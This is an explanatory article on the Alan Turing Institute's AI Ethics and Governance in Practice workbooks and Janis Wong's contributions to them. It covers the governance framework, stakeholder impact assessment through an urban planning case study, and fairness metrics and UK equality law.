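# Janis Wong and the Turing Institute's AI Ethics and Governance in Practice workbooks

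## The programme and Janis Wong's part in it

The AI Ethics and Governance in Practice programme is a series of eight training workbooks from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. The workbooks are for public bodies that build, buy or use AI systems. Each one pairs explanatory reading with exercises for a group workshop, and all eight are part of a single method, the Process-Based Governance (PBG) Framework. Under this method, a project team decides early which checks it will carry out at each stage of an AI project, who is responsible for each, and where it will record the results. The institute also publishes the workbooks online, where it calls them modules.

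Janis Wong, one of the authors, has a background in law and computer science and joined the Turing as a postdoctoral researcher after a doctorate at the University of St Andrews. Wong's personal website describes the doctorate as an interdisciplinary PhD in computer science on data protection and data governance, and says it won the Council of Europe's Stefano Rodotà Award for the best data protection thesis. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), the fourth workbook, gives Wong's affiliation as the Turing. Wong has since become a policy adviser on data and technology law at the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales. Wong's site lists the workbooks and a separate ethics framework for the Ministry of Justice, also from the Turing years. That framework is called SAFE-D and is distinct from the similarly named SSAFE-D Principles at the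 centre of the workbooks.

### From the 2019 guidance to eight workbooks

The series grew out of *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, written in 2019 by David Leslie, who directs ethics and responsible innovation research at the Turing. The institute's Public Policy Programme published it with the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service as the UK government's official guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector. In it, the Alan Turing Institute (2019) promised that a companion workbook with case studies, exercises and practical tools would follow "shortly".

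The planned workbook took four years and became a series of eight. In a short brief, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), the institute traces the series to the government's 2021 National AI Strategy, which it says recommended turning the guidance into "a series of practice-based workbooks". In the series' introductory workbook, also titled *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) report only that the strategy named an update and expansion of the guidance as a "key action". On either account, the strategy revived and enlarged an existing idea, since the plan for a workbook was already two years old.

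The team worked from 2021 to 2023, funded by the Office for AI and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of research. Say (2023) reported in *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI* on 12 December 2023 that the institute had published the first four workbooks and was preparing the other four and a digital platform. The platform was running by March 2024, the date of the Alan Turing Institute's *Accessibility Statement* for it. That month the institute also posted the sustainability and fairness workbooks to a preprint server, so they appear under both 2023 and 2024. The remaining four workbooks followed in 2024. Queen Mary University of London, where Leslie is a professor, wrote up the launch event.

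Much of the method is older than the series. Leslie's 2019 guidance already contained the PBG Framework, the SUM Values (a set of ethical values for judging whether a project is permissible) and the Stakeholder Impact Assessment (SIA), a written assessment of a project's possible harms and benefits. Leslie and colleagues present the PBG Framework in the Introduction as the one from 2019, and the Alan Turing Institute does the same on the programme's website. Wong and the others who joined later did not devise these tools. They could add what the 2019 guidance had promised but lacked, especially the case studies and workshop exercises, along with a fuller explanation of each principle.

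### The PBG Framework and the six principles

Leslie and colleagues build the framework in three levels, from the general to the concrete. The SUM Values form the base, and a team uses them to discuss whether a project is ethically acceptable. The six SSAFE-D Principles build on these values and set practical goals for a project: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. The third level is a plan that assigns specific "governance actions" to specific points in the project's life. Leslie and colleagues use the name PBG Framework for both this plan and the whole structure.

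Each principle comes with a goal and with the actions that are supposed to achieve it.

| Principle | What the team must secure | Governance actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Continuous sensitivity to the project's real-world impacts | Stakeholder Engagement Process; Stakeholder Impact Assessment |
| Safety | A system that is accurate, reliable, secure and robust | Safety Self-Assessment and Risk Management |
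| Accountability | Answerability and auditability from start to finish | PBG Log |
| Fairness | A minimum threshold of discriminatory non-harm, and mitigation of bias | Bias Self-Assessment; Bias Risk Management; Fairness Position Statement |
| Explainability | The ability to explain and justify both the project's processes and the outcomes that AI supports | Explainability Assurance Management |
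| Data stewardship | Data quality, integrity, protection and privacy | Data Factsheet |

The Alan Turing Institute uses "sustainability" mainly to refer to harm to people over time, rather than the energy use and carbon a newcomer would expect. *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), its guide for the Department for Business and Trade, uses the term to cover the risk of exposing people to harm even well after the system has gone live and the project has ended. Under data stewardship, the institute separates the quality of a dataset (whether it is relevant, representative, complete and up to date) from its integrity, which concerns how the data change over the life of the project and whether anyone can trace those changes. The institute's data stewardship module explains that this matters because data shape what a model can learn.

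The Alan Turing Institute acknowledges in the guide for the department that no list of principles can cover everything. It names data protection law, human rights law and the Public Sector Equality Duty (under which the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to equality) as further considerations. A team that has worked through all six principles may therefore still have legal obligations to meet.

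The plan follows a project through twelve stages. The design stages are project planning, problem formulation, data extraction or procurement, and data analysis. The development stages are data preparation, model selection and training, model testing and validation, and a written report on the model. In deployment, the team puts the system into service, trains its users, monitors the system, and eventually updates or retires it. In its diagram of the cycle, the Alan Turing Institute places governance actions such as the SIA and the checks on bias and safety in more than one phase, since a risk that can't be seen during planning may appear once a model exists or staff begin to rely on it.

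What holds the plan together is a document, the PBG Log. Leslie and colleagues describe two steps: the team first establishes which controls suit the project, and then logs its activities against them. The log names each governance action, the people and roles involved in it, the dates for follow-up and reassessment, and the rules for recording activity. The institute explains how a team arrives at its controls in the Alan Turing Institute's *Governance*, part of a related online course. During planning, the team drafts a Project Summary Report (PS Report), which records the project's scope, stakeholders and possible impacts, and answers five questions about its own governance in it:

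- Do the planned actions mitigate the possible harms in proportion to their size?
- Is there an unbroken chain of human accountability through design, development and deployment?
- How will the team make sure that people understand the roles it has given them?
- What controls will apply to components from outside suppliers?
- What controls will apply to data from outside suppliers?

The team returns to these questions each time it repeats the SIA, and changes the plan if the answers have changed.

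The controls are meant to be proportionate, so a tool that does not directly affect people's lives, is not safety-critical and uses no sensitive data may need fewer of them. This is sensible because a council that had to run every check on a tool for sorting meeting notes would soon stop running them. But it also makes the controls depend heavily on the team's own first estimate of the risk, and a team in a hurry has a reason to estimate low. The Alan Turing Institute warns that an early assessment may miss harms, and wants a strong accountability regime for every project regardless of its apparent risk. That helps with honest mistakes, but does less about a team that would rather not find any harms, unless somebody outside the team reads the log.

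### Accountability and explainability

The Alan Turing Institute offers the accountability workbook as material for setting up an "end-to-end accountability framework", with examples from education. According to the institute's *Accountability in AI*, from the same related course, the framework is needed because a statistical model cannot answer for a decision as an official can, and so many people have a hand in an AI system (managers, engineers, data buyers, policy staff, front-line users) that it is hard to say which of them should. A team therefore needs both answerability and auditability. Answerability means that a human is responsible for every step, and that competent people can justify both the result and the process in plain language. Auditability means keeping records of how the team designed and built the system, who was accountable (suppliers included), what governance actions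 were taken, and where the data came from and what happened to them. The institute gives anticipatory accountability, which covers work done before launch, priority over remedial accountability, which comes after. In its examples, engineers who are choosing which variables to feed a model log who took part in the choice and why. If a rejected job applicant later wants assurance that the software that filtered the CVs was not biased, the people running it need those logs to answer. Leslie (2019), in *Principle of Accountability, key considerations*, an extract from the original guidance, already uses the same terms and largely the same sentences.

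Explainability is the principle that the person on the receiving end of a decision is most likely to notice. The Alan Turing Institute organises its explainability workbook, which draws on social care, around two questions: what does a team need to explain, and to whom? In the Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, again from the related course, transparency has two parts. One is interpretability, which means knowing how and why a model behaved as it did. The other is justifiability, which means being able to show that both the outcome and the way the team reached it were sound. A team therefore owes people an account of its process (that it followed good practice throughout) and an account of the particular outcome in everyday language. The course sorts explanations into six types:

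- **Rationale:** why the system produced this result.
- **Responsibility:** who built and manages it, and whom to contact for a human review.
- **Data:** what information about the person went into the decision, and what data the team used to train and test the model.
- **Fairness:** what the team did about bias, and whether similar people received similar treatment.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is.
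- **Impact:** what the decision may mean for the person and for society.

Most of a team's work is collecting this material during the project, because much of it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. In its guide for the Department for Business and Trade, the Alan Turing Institute notes that explainability can conflict with confidentiality or safety, and admits that even the people who chose or developed a model sometimes struggle to understand it completely.

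One example in the course is wrong in a way that could matter in practice. Under accuracy, the Alan Turing Institute suggests "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives". Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, so raising it reduces false positives but often increases false negatives. If a social care team is screening for children at risk and a missed child is the worst error, it should track sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model catches.

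### Who the workbooks are for

The workbooks are mainly for civil servants. Some, whom Leslie and colleagues call AI Ethics Champions, run workshops for colleagues in their own organisation, and the others attend. Each workbook therefore has two editions, an annotated one with instructions for facilitators and a plain one for participants. Both groups read the "Key Concepts" half beforehand and work through the "Activities" half together. Leslie and colleagues assume no technical background. The Introduction explains what a dataset is and how a model learns from one before discussing ethics.

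A session is more like a seminar than compliance training. In the activities for the Introduction, participants draw a collective image of AI, look at public sector uses in which they might be data subjects, map the stages of a project, and finally return to their drawing. They also practise with a checklist called CARE and Act: consider context, anticipate impacts, reflect on purposes and power, engage inclusively, and act transparently and responsibly. The institute adapted it from an earlier framework by the research council that helped fund the workbooks.

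Participants practise on case studies that resemble public sector work but do not refer to specific AI projects. This makes it easier for officials to speak freely, because no department's system is being judged, but participants never see how the method worked on a real system. The Alan Turing Institute intends the tools for real projects as well as for training. The material carries an open licence, so people outside government may use it too.

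### Which workbooks credit Wong

Each workbook in the programme has its own list of authors, and the lists differ. The order, subjects and sectors below follow the Alan Turing Institute's online list of modules, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*.

| No. | Workbook | Subject | Case-study sector | Wong credited as author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Ethics and Governance in Practice: An Introduction | Basics of AI and machine learning; the PBG Framework | Multiple sectors | No |
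| 2 | AI Sustainability in Practice Part One | Foundations for sustainable AI projects | Urban planning | Yes |
| 3 | AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two | Sustainability throughout the AI workflow | Urban planning | Yes |
| 4 | AI Fairness in Practice | Fairness in its social context | Healthcare | Yes |
| 5 | Responsible Data Stewardship in Practice | Ethical handling of data | Policing and criminal justice | Not established |
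| 6 | AI Safety in Practice | Technical safety of AI systems | Transport | No |
| 7 | AI Explainability in Practice | Explaining AI-supported outcomes | Social care | Not established |
| 8 | AI Accountability in Practice | End-to-end accountability | Education | Not established |

Wong has confirmed credits on three workbooks, all in the first half of the series: the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024), and the fairness workbook. There could be more, as Wong may also have worked on the data stewardship, explainability or accountability workbooks. Wong's doctorate makes data stewardship the natural one to check first, but does not establish a credit.

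The Introduction has eleven authors. The fairness workbook has the same eleven plus Wong and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who are listed last. The authors don't explain the order, so a late place may not indicate a smaller share of the work, as it might in many fields. The record for the safety workbook, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024), lists nine authors, not including Wong.

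In the fairness workbook's acknowledgements, Leslie and colleagues thank Wong and Sabeehah Mahomed, both of the Turing, for "their meticulous peer review and timely feedback". Wong is also listed as an author, and it is odd for an author to peer review the same text. Wong may have commented on a draft as a colleague and then contributed enough to join the authors, but this is a guess. The review was internal and at least one reviewer had a stake in the result, so it should not carry the weight of an outside referee's approval.

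Despite these credits, Wong is not listed on the programme's website, where the Alan Turing Institute names a current team of four (Leslie, Ann Borda, Antonella Perini and Smera Jayadeva) and six past contributors. Leslie's (2024) slide presentation, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice Programme*, lists the same four and fewer earlier contributors, again without Wong. The omission means little, because the website also leaves out Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Michael Katell and Claudia Fischer, who co-wrote both the Introduction and the fairness workbook. The institute refers readers to each module's acknowledgements page for the full list of contributors.

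## The sustainability workbooks: values, stakeholders and impact assessment

The two sustainability workbooks turn the programme's broad sense of "sustainability" into a procedure. In Part Two, the Alan Turing Institute starts from the everyday meaning of the word, looking after something over time, and concludes that one check at the start of a project is not enough. The workbooks cover the environment only briefly. The values mention the biosphere, and the assessment template has one question about future generations and the planet, but neither workbook gives a method for measuring how much electricity a model uses.

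### From four hazards to four values

In Part One, the Alan Turing Institute accepts that no fixed list of ethical values could win universal agreement, so it starts from four kinds of harm that AI systems can cause and pairs each with a value. The values draw on bioethics and human rights, both of which the institute presents as responses to real abuses, such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, which was conducted without its subjects' knowledge or consent.

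One example runs through all four SUM Values: software that analyses a psychiatric patient's speech and suggests follow-up questions to the psychiatrist.

| Hazard | Value | How the psychiatric software could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | **Respect** the dignity of individual persons | The patient is uncomfortable with automatic analysis of their speech |
| Loss of human connection | **Connect** with each other sincerely, openly and inclusively | The software damages the relationship between patient and psychiatrist |
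| Poor or hazardous outcomes | **Care** for the wellbeing of each and all | Poor data lead to errors that harm the patient |
| Bias and injustice | **Protect** social values, justice and the public interest | Developers train the software on one part of the population, and it discriminates against others |

The values overlap. A single unrepresentative dataset, for example, could breach both Care and Protect. This overlap would be a defect in a scoring system, but the institute intends the values as "a launching point" for discussion. In practice, they give a data scientist and a planning officer shared words for their concerns about a project.

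### Finding out whom the project affects

To apply the values, a team needs to know whose dignity or wellbeing is at stake. The team first works through the three steps of the Stakeholder Engagement Process internally, using planning documents and desk research.

The team begins by describing the system, its setting and its data, and listing the people it may affect. For each group, the team notes any characteristics that the Equality Act protects, such as age or disability, and any wider "vulnerability factors", such as overcrowded housing. It then considers how the system could affect each group under the SUM Values, and ranks the groups by "salience". A group is salient if the project could affect its legitimate interests, if it can influence the project, or if it has an urgent claim. This definition fits poorly with the workshop exercise, in which participants prioritise the people with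 the *least* influence. The exercise is the better guide, because influential groups, such as property developers, can usually make themselves heard without a council's help.

Next, the team examines itself, which the institute calls positionality reflection. Members consider how their identity, education, class background and place in the organisation shape what they notice and miss. In the workshop they draw a hot-air balloon, with the team's strengths as hot air and its limitations as sandbags, and list the viewpoints the team lacks. The facilitators' notes include a sensible warning that a diverse team gains little if its marginalised members have no say in decisions. The accompanying chart is cruder, sorting people into advantaged and disadvantaged groups by traits such as ethnicity and national origin. A Black French landlord in the case study therefore counts as disadvantaged on both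 counts, although he owns commercial property in the borough. Wealth is covered in a separate chart, so a team needs to read the two together.

Finally, the team decides how much control to give the people it has identified. The institute offers four objectives.

| Objective | What it means for the impact assessment | Control | Possible methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The team publishes it | Low | Newsletters, public events |
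| Consult | The team invites comments and considers them in future assessments | Low | Surveys, interviews |
| Partner | The team and stakeholders carry it out together and share the decision on whether the project is justifiable | Moderate | Focus groups, citizens' panels |
| Empower | Stakeholders carry out their own and decide whether the project is justifiable | High | Citizens' juries or assemblies |

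The greater the risk, and the more viewpoints the team lacks, the more control it should give stakeholders. The choice of method depends on what participants need, such as childcare, transport or payment, and on what the team can afford. Each method has drawbacks. A survey limits people to the questions the team thought of, and a few powerful voices can steer a focus group. The institute also warns that engagement can become "cosmetic", a way to legitimise a project without giving anyone real influence. If a team lacks the time or money for the level of engagement the risks call for, it should write down why it settled for less.

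All of this goes into the PS Report. Its template has four parts: the project and its stakeholders, the positionality reflection, the engagement objective and the engagement method. The questions include how many people the system would affect if it grew as planned, which parts come from outside suppliers, and what dangers could follow if staff used the system for something it wasn't built to do. The team uses the report to carry out the impact assessment, then revises the report in light of the results, and repeats this at each later stage.

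### The Stakeholder Impact Assessment

Part Two contains a three-section template for the SIA. A team completes the first section while defining the problem, the second after testing the model, and the third at intervals after launch.

The design part starts with the question of "whether building an AI model or tool is the right solution". To answer it, the team has to consider existing processes, users' needs, the available data and resources, the policy problem, and the complexity of the setting. This is a good place to start, because a team already filling in an impact assessment may be treating the decision to build as settled. The template then has a question about the definition of the target variable, the outcome that the model predicts: "Is this a fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable definition?" Further questions cover effects on individuals (autonomy, health and privacy) and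 on society (equal treatment, social cohesion and participation in public life). The team also adds questions specific to its sector and revisits the PS Report.

In the development part, the team checks whether the trained model still matches the original assessment and whether new concerns have arisen. It also sets dates for public consultation and for the next assessment. After launch, the team answers questions about what has happened, including "Have any unintended harmful consequences ensued". It also considers whether its maintenance of the model has kept up with changes in the population.

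Repeating the assessment matters because both the project and the world around it change. For example, a model for children's social care might treat a parent's own childhood in foster care as a sign of risk. If foster care improves, that link weakens, but a model trained on old records will go on flagging those families, penalising them for a risk that has fallen.

In the deployment exercise, participants compare the existing SIA with the system's measured effects. This is probably the most useful thing to do after launch, but the template's blank deployment form has no question about it, so a team using the form should add one. The template also sets no threshold at which a project must stop, so that decision depends on how the team weighs its answers.

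### Weighing values that conflict

The institute offers two approaches from moral philosophy for this weighing. On a consequences-based view, the right action is the one that produces the most good. On a principles-based view, some duties hold even when breaking them would produce more good. The institute suggests that which should come first depends on context. Consequences matter more when lying to a murderer at the door would save someone hiding in the cellar, while principles matter more when someone could advance their career by taking credit for a colleague's work.

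Strict followers of either school would reject this pragmatic mixture. Immanuel Kant, the best-known defender of the principles-based view, held that even the lie to the murderer was wrong. A team can still use the two approaches to set out what it would gain and which commitments it would break. But it can't use them to decide which approach to prefer, and the disagreement is often about that choice.

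The institute therefore relies heavily on good discussion, in which people are sincere, free from coercion and equally able to contribute. It concedes that real discussions seldom work like this and that dominant groups often steer them to protect their own interests. It recommends looking openly at the power differences between officials, scientists and residents, and giving training and technical resources to those who have lacked them. Such support would help residents who can't follow a model's test results more than those who understand the results but depend on the council for a home.

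### The urban planning case study

The case study used throughout both workbooks puts participants in the planning team of a fictional borough with a housing crisis. Homelessness applications have risen by 25% in three years, and the number of households in temporary accommodation by 53%. The council wants 10,000 new homes in ten years, half of them affordable. Its planners take up to ten months to allocate sites and consider only those that developers, landowners and estate agents propose. Each planning application then takes up to three more months, including consultation with neighbours.

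The council proposes a machine learning model that would classify every site in the borough as suitable or unsuitable for housing. Planners would review the suitable sites and put them to a three-month public consultation. Sites that passed would be pre-approved for development. Neighbours would no longer be consulted on individual applications, and planners would have two working weeks to check each application against building standards. If they didn't reply in time, the application would be approved.

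The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It would learn from 1,300 local sites, with 1,000 for training and 300 for testing (the institute calls this a 70/30 split, but it is closer to 77/23). Half are labelled "suitable" because the council has already accepted them for housing, and half are labelled "unsuitable" because it has not allocated them. The facilitators' notes rightly warn that past decisions may contain bias. A more basic flaw is that many sites were never allocated under the old method because nobody proposed them. The model is supposed to discover these sites, but it would learn from this data to reject them.

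**Planning.** Participants draft the PS Report using eleven profiles, eight of affected people and three of team members. Hayley, who lives in an overcrowded flat with her family, could get a home sooner, but perhaps far from her autistic son's specialist school. Terry works in a corner shop and fears that new development will push up his rent. Ali, who is 17, helps run a community garden that the model could select. George could lose the lease on his restaurant. Strangely, the facilitators' answer sheet lists no potential benefits from a scheme to build affordable homes faster for Nick, who is in emergency accommodation, so participants should treat the sheet as a starting point.

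**Design.** Participants complete the first SIA in the roles of these characters and then work on conflicts of values, mainly the one between speed and consultation. Faster approval would serve the public interest by providing homes, but remove a process through which residents and council staff build trust, which the Connect value protects. On a consequences-based view, the new homes might outweigh the damage to social cohesion, but on a principles-based view, the council may not trade residents' say over their neighbourhood for efficiency. Each group records a plan for balancing the values, and the whole team votes on whether to build the system.

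The council goes ahead with the model but makes three amendments. "Suitable" now means only that developers may apply for permission, neighbours get their consultation back, and the council will introduce it in one small area and expand it only after further SIAs.

**Development.** In the second SIA, the team records that it has updated the model for a new policy that lets developers turn commercial buildings into housing, and names local business owners as a group now at greater risk. The model had also been finding too few sites, because it accepted only those with little green or public space. The team removed that feature, and the model found more. This technical change in effect dropped a planning policy, since the model had presumably learned from past decisions in which planners spared green space. The test results were acceptable, but accuracy on old labels could not have shown that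 a policy had been dropped.

**Deployment.** The third SIA uses feedback from the first area. Planners report faster reviews and more development. Terry says that newcomers are pricing out residents, and a developer has applied to build over Ali's garden. George reports that landlords are refusing to renew leases. Katherine, who is 73, has a new home adapted to her needs, but the only nearby leisure centre closed last year and the model was using old data. Participants trace each complaint to a cause and decide whether to update the model or withdraw it. The answer sheet links the garden complaint to the definition of "suitable", although the missing green-space feature explains it more directly.

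If participants update the model, green space regains some protection and the council stays on track to meet its housing target, but rents remain a concern and small businesses keep losing their premises. If they withdraw it, residents help decide what "affordable" should mean, but housebuilding slows to its old pace. This is the strongest part of the exercise, because much of the remaining harm comes from council policy, which the team can't fix by retraining a model.

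### How the SIA compares with other assessments

Public bodies already carry out two related assessments. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) examines whether a project's use of personal data is necessary and proportionate, and what risks it creates. An equality impact assessment (EIA) examines how a decision affects people with protected characteristics. The Alan Turing Institute wants the SIA to supplement both and describes them as "obligatory", but DPIAs are required only in some cases and EIAs are not required in England.

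According to *Data protection impact assessments*, official guidance for businesses in Northern Ireland, an organisation must carry out a DPIA when its processing is likely to put individuals at high risk. The institute gives the same condition just before using the word "obligatory". Many public sector AI projects will meet it. In *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, the data protection regulator (the ICO) lists warning signs such as innovative technology, large-scale data and automated decisions with significant effects. Two of these usually call for a DPIA, although this is not a strict rule.

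English public bodies must meet the Public Sector Equality Duty, but the law does not require a particular document. The UK Government's *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023) sets out "no prescribed process" for meeting the duty or keeping records of it, and treats "equality impact assessment" (EIA) as a name people sometimes give to the decision-maker's records. Its *Letter to ministers on Public Sector Equality Duty assessments* confirms that the law requires no specific format. In *Meeting your public sector equality duties*, the equality regulator, the EHRC, calls an EIA good practice in England and describes a specific duty to assess equality impact only in Scotland and Wales. An English council should still keep a written record, because a court can quash a decision if the council did not properly consider equality.

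The institute's description of EIAs is also out of date. It refers to duties on race, gender and disability, but a single duty covering more characteristics replaced them in April 2011.

Still, the institute is right that the two assessments leave gaps, and the planning case shows how large they can be. The model mainly uses data about land and buildings, so a DPIA might find few problems. An EIA would cover Katherine's age and disability, but Terry's problem is financial, and the UK Government advises that considering class does not help a body meet the equality duty unless class clearly correlates with a protected characteristic. Only the SIA clearly covers Terry's rent or the loss of Ali's garden.

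### Where the method is weakest

The SIA lacks the outside checks that support the other two. An organisation must consult the ICO if its DPIA finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, and the equality regulator or a resident can take a breach of the equality duty to court. Nobody has to carry out an SIA, so a reluctant council can skip it. The institute argues that doing one demonstrates due diligence, builds public confidence and reveals risks that the team had not seen, which are good reasons for a conscientious council.

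Making the SIA compulsory might not be enough either. Scottish bodies have specific duties on EIAs, but in Engender's *Joint Statement from Equality Stakeholders on the Public Sector Equality Duty* (2026), campaigners describe poor compliance and weak enforcement after 13 years. Because they want reform, they have reason to stress the failures, but they also cite evidence from the regulator.

Self-assessment is a harder problem. In the case study, the product manager, Michael, helps judge whether a project he proposed is ethical. He hopes to move into AI work, and the answer sheet lists a boost to his career among the project's possible benefits. To address this problem, the institute combines positionality reflection with stakeholders who can challenge the team's findings. This should catch honest blind spots, but the team also recommends how much power those stakeholders will have and writes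 the report they work from.

The exercise makes this look easier than it is. If participants recommend only informing or consulting residents, the fictional council overrules them and chooses partnership. If they vote against building the system, the council builds an amended version anyway. Participants therefore never see what happens when engagement is too weak, or practise stopping a project before it starts. Publication offers some protection, since even the weakest objective, Inform, means making the SIA public. English bodies do not have to publish their EIAs, and the UK Government warns that expecting publication could have a "chilling effect" on what decision-makers write down. That risk applies to SIAs too, but SIAs have no regulator, so public scrutiny may be their only outside check.

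Engagement also takes time. A citizens' jury brings together 12 to 24 people for two to seven days, and a team may need to consult people again at each later SIA. The institute recommends keeping engagement, like its other controls, in proportion to the risk. The equality regulator similarly asks bodies to match the effort they put into equality assessments to the potential impact, in a guide that Local Government Lawyer quotes. This is reasonable for small projects, but it saves large ones little time, and engagement may remove the delay-cutting features that made their systems attractive. The fictional council wanted its model partly to avoid consulting neighbours, and its amendments restored that consultation. The model can still search the whole borough and gather information about each site in one place. Whether that is worth the cost of building it depends on the SIA's first question,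 about whether AI is the right solution, which the exercise never revisits.

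## The fairness workbook: finding and reducing bias in an AI project

An SIA covers every kind of harm a project might cause. The fairness workbook, which Wong co-wrote and reviewed, concentrates on the harm done when an AI system treats some groups worse than others. Leslie and colleagues accept that cultures and legal systems disagree about what fairness means, but they find much more agreement on its core, which is that all people have equal moral worth and nobody should suffer discrimination. They therefore set a minimum standard for every project, "discriminatory non-harm", which requires the team to look for and reduce biases that could lead to discrimination or harassment. The standard applies to medical data as well as social data, and a public body that buys a system should make the supplier show what it has done about bias.

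### What the law counts as discrimination

The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Leslie and colleagues describe three ways of wronging people because of these characteristics.

| Kind | Meaning | Everyday example | AI example |
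|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Unwanted behaviour, linked to a protected characteristic, that violates someone's dignity or creates an offensive environment | An employer makes a racist remark in front of an employee of that race | A public service chatbot gives racist or sexist replies when customers enter certain names |
| Direct discrimination | Treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic | An employer rejects a well-qualified applicant because of their age | A CV filter learns from years of hiring mostly white men, and rejects women and ethnic minority applicants |
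| Indirect discrimination | Applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a disadvantage | A job advertisement asks for native English speakers | A health service offers diagnosis through a smartphone app that many older people cannot use |

The CV filter is harder to classify than the table suggests. It rejects people based on proxies, details that correlate with race or sex, so a court might treat it as indirect discrimination. The classification matters because an organisation can sometimes defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The workbook's definition omits this defence.

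The PSED requires more than avoiding these wrongs. According to the EHRC, which wrote the workbook's pages on the duty, a public body must consider, before going ahead with an AI system, how it could affect people with protected characteristics. The body must then monitor the actual effects during and after the system's introduction. The same applies to a contractor that uses AI to deliver a public function. Both steps need evidence, such as complaints, court cases and the experience of other organisations with similar technology. If the body expects unlawful discrimination, it should not use the system. If it expects some groups to be at a disadvantage, it must consider how to reduce this. If problems appear later, it may have to change the system or stop using it.

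Leslie and colleagues also say the PSED requires reducing inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage, but the wording they quote appears to come from a separate duty in the same Act.

### From the data to the finished model

The workbook divides fairness into six kinds, according to where bias can enter. The first, data fairness, is about whether the data suit the task and represent the people the system will affect. In one example, developers use patients' medical records to train a system to diagnose autism. The system misses girls because researchers have mostly studied autism in boys, which has made clinicians more likely to diagnose it in boys. Collecting more of these records would not help, because the error is in the diagnoses. Leslie and colleagues want people who know the field to check the data sources. They also want the team to start a Data Factsheet at the beginning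 of the project, recording where the data came from and why the team considers them representative, sufficient, accurate, recent and relevant.

Application fairness concerns the purpose of the system. If a health service replaces a telephone helpline with a chatbot, some older or poorer people may lose access to advice. The team should find out whether the people affected accept the goal before it considers whether an accurate system is possible. Communities with a history of heavy police surveillance, for example, may object to live facial recognition at public events however accurate it is.

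Model design and development fairness covers the choices that turn a goal into a working model. The workbook's best example draws on a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Hospital administrators wanted to give extra care to the patients who needed it most, and used past healthcare costs to measure need. Less had been spent on patients from racial minorities because they had faced barriers to getting care. The model therefore gave them lower scores than equally ill patients from the majority. To prevent this, technical staff, policy staff and affected people should question the target variable together before training. After training, the team should check the model for hidden proxies and compare its performance across groups.

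In another of the workbook's cases, a model helps doctors decide which patients to discharge. Poorer patients tend to have shorter medical records, and the model treats a short record as a sign of low risk, so doctors may send these patients home too soon. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) on four projects it funded, describes a similar weakness in a real model. Researchers at King's College London tested a model for predicting cardiac arrest on more than 10,000 patient records and found that it did worse for patients with short records, including younger people and emergency admissions. After they redesigned it, its performance was stable across record lengths. This supports the workbook's advice to test subgroups, but record length is not a protected characteristic, so a team that compared only the groups in the Equality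 Act might have found a gap for younger patients without finding its cause.

### Fairness metrics and why they conflict

For metric-based fairness, a team chooses a formula that compares the model's results or errors across groups. Bias can enter here when a good overall score hides poor performance for one group. Leslie and colleagues define six metrics in words. Two concern individuals. The first requires similar results for people with similar relevant qualifications, and the second requires that a person get the same result they would have received as a member of a different group. The other four compare groups.

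Three of the group metrics are easy to write as formulas. Suppose a model selects patients for extra care. TP is the number of patients in need that it selects, FN is the number in need that it misses, and FP is the number not in need that it selects.

| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all patients whom the model selects | (TP + FP) / all patients in the group |
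| True positive rate parity | The share of patients in need whom the model selects | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Positive predictive value parity | The share of selected patients who are in need | TP / (TP + FP) |

The fourth, equalised odds, requires true positive rate parity and equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of patients *without* need whom the model selects.

In an invented example of how these metrics conflict, groups A and B have 100 patients each, and 50 patients in A and 20 in B need care. A perfect model selects exactly those 70. The hospital could instead select 35 from each group, starting with those in need, so that the selection rates match.

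| | Perfect model, group A | Perfect model, group B | Equal selection, group A | Equal selection, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients selected | 50 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Share of patients in need selected | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Patients selected without need | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The perfect model fails demographic parity. Equal selection achieves it, but 15 people in group A go without care they need, while 15 in group B receive care they don't need.

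Giving up demographic parity does not remove the conflict, because real models make mistakes. Suppose that, in both groups, a model selects 80% of the patients in need and 20% of the others. It satisfies equalised odds, but 80% of its selections are right in group A (40 people in need and 10 not), compared with only half in group B (16 of each). *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites mathematical proofs that such conflicts are unavoidable when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but the team still has to decide which inequality to accept.

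The example also assumes that the hospital knows who needs care. If it measured need by past costs, as in the Obermeyer case, a model could achieve true positive rate parity in the recorded data while missing many sick people in the group that had cost less. Demographic parity doesn't use the recorded outcome, so it can be a useful warning sign when a team has reason to distrust its records.

Leslie and colleagues leave the metrics unranked and ask the team to choose jointly across disciplines, considering the practical consequences of each metric for the specific use and taking legal advice where necessary. The team also has to check that it can measure what it has chosen, since comparing groups requires data on protected characteristics, which may be missing or unreliable. Separate checks on race and sex, for example, may miss a problem that mainly affects Black women.

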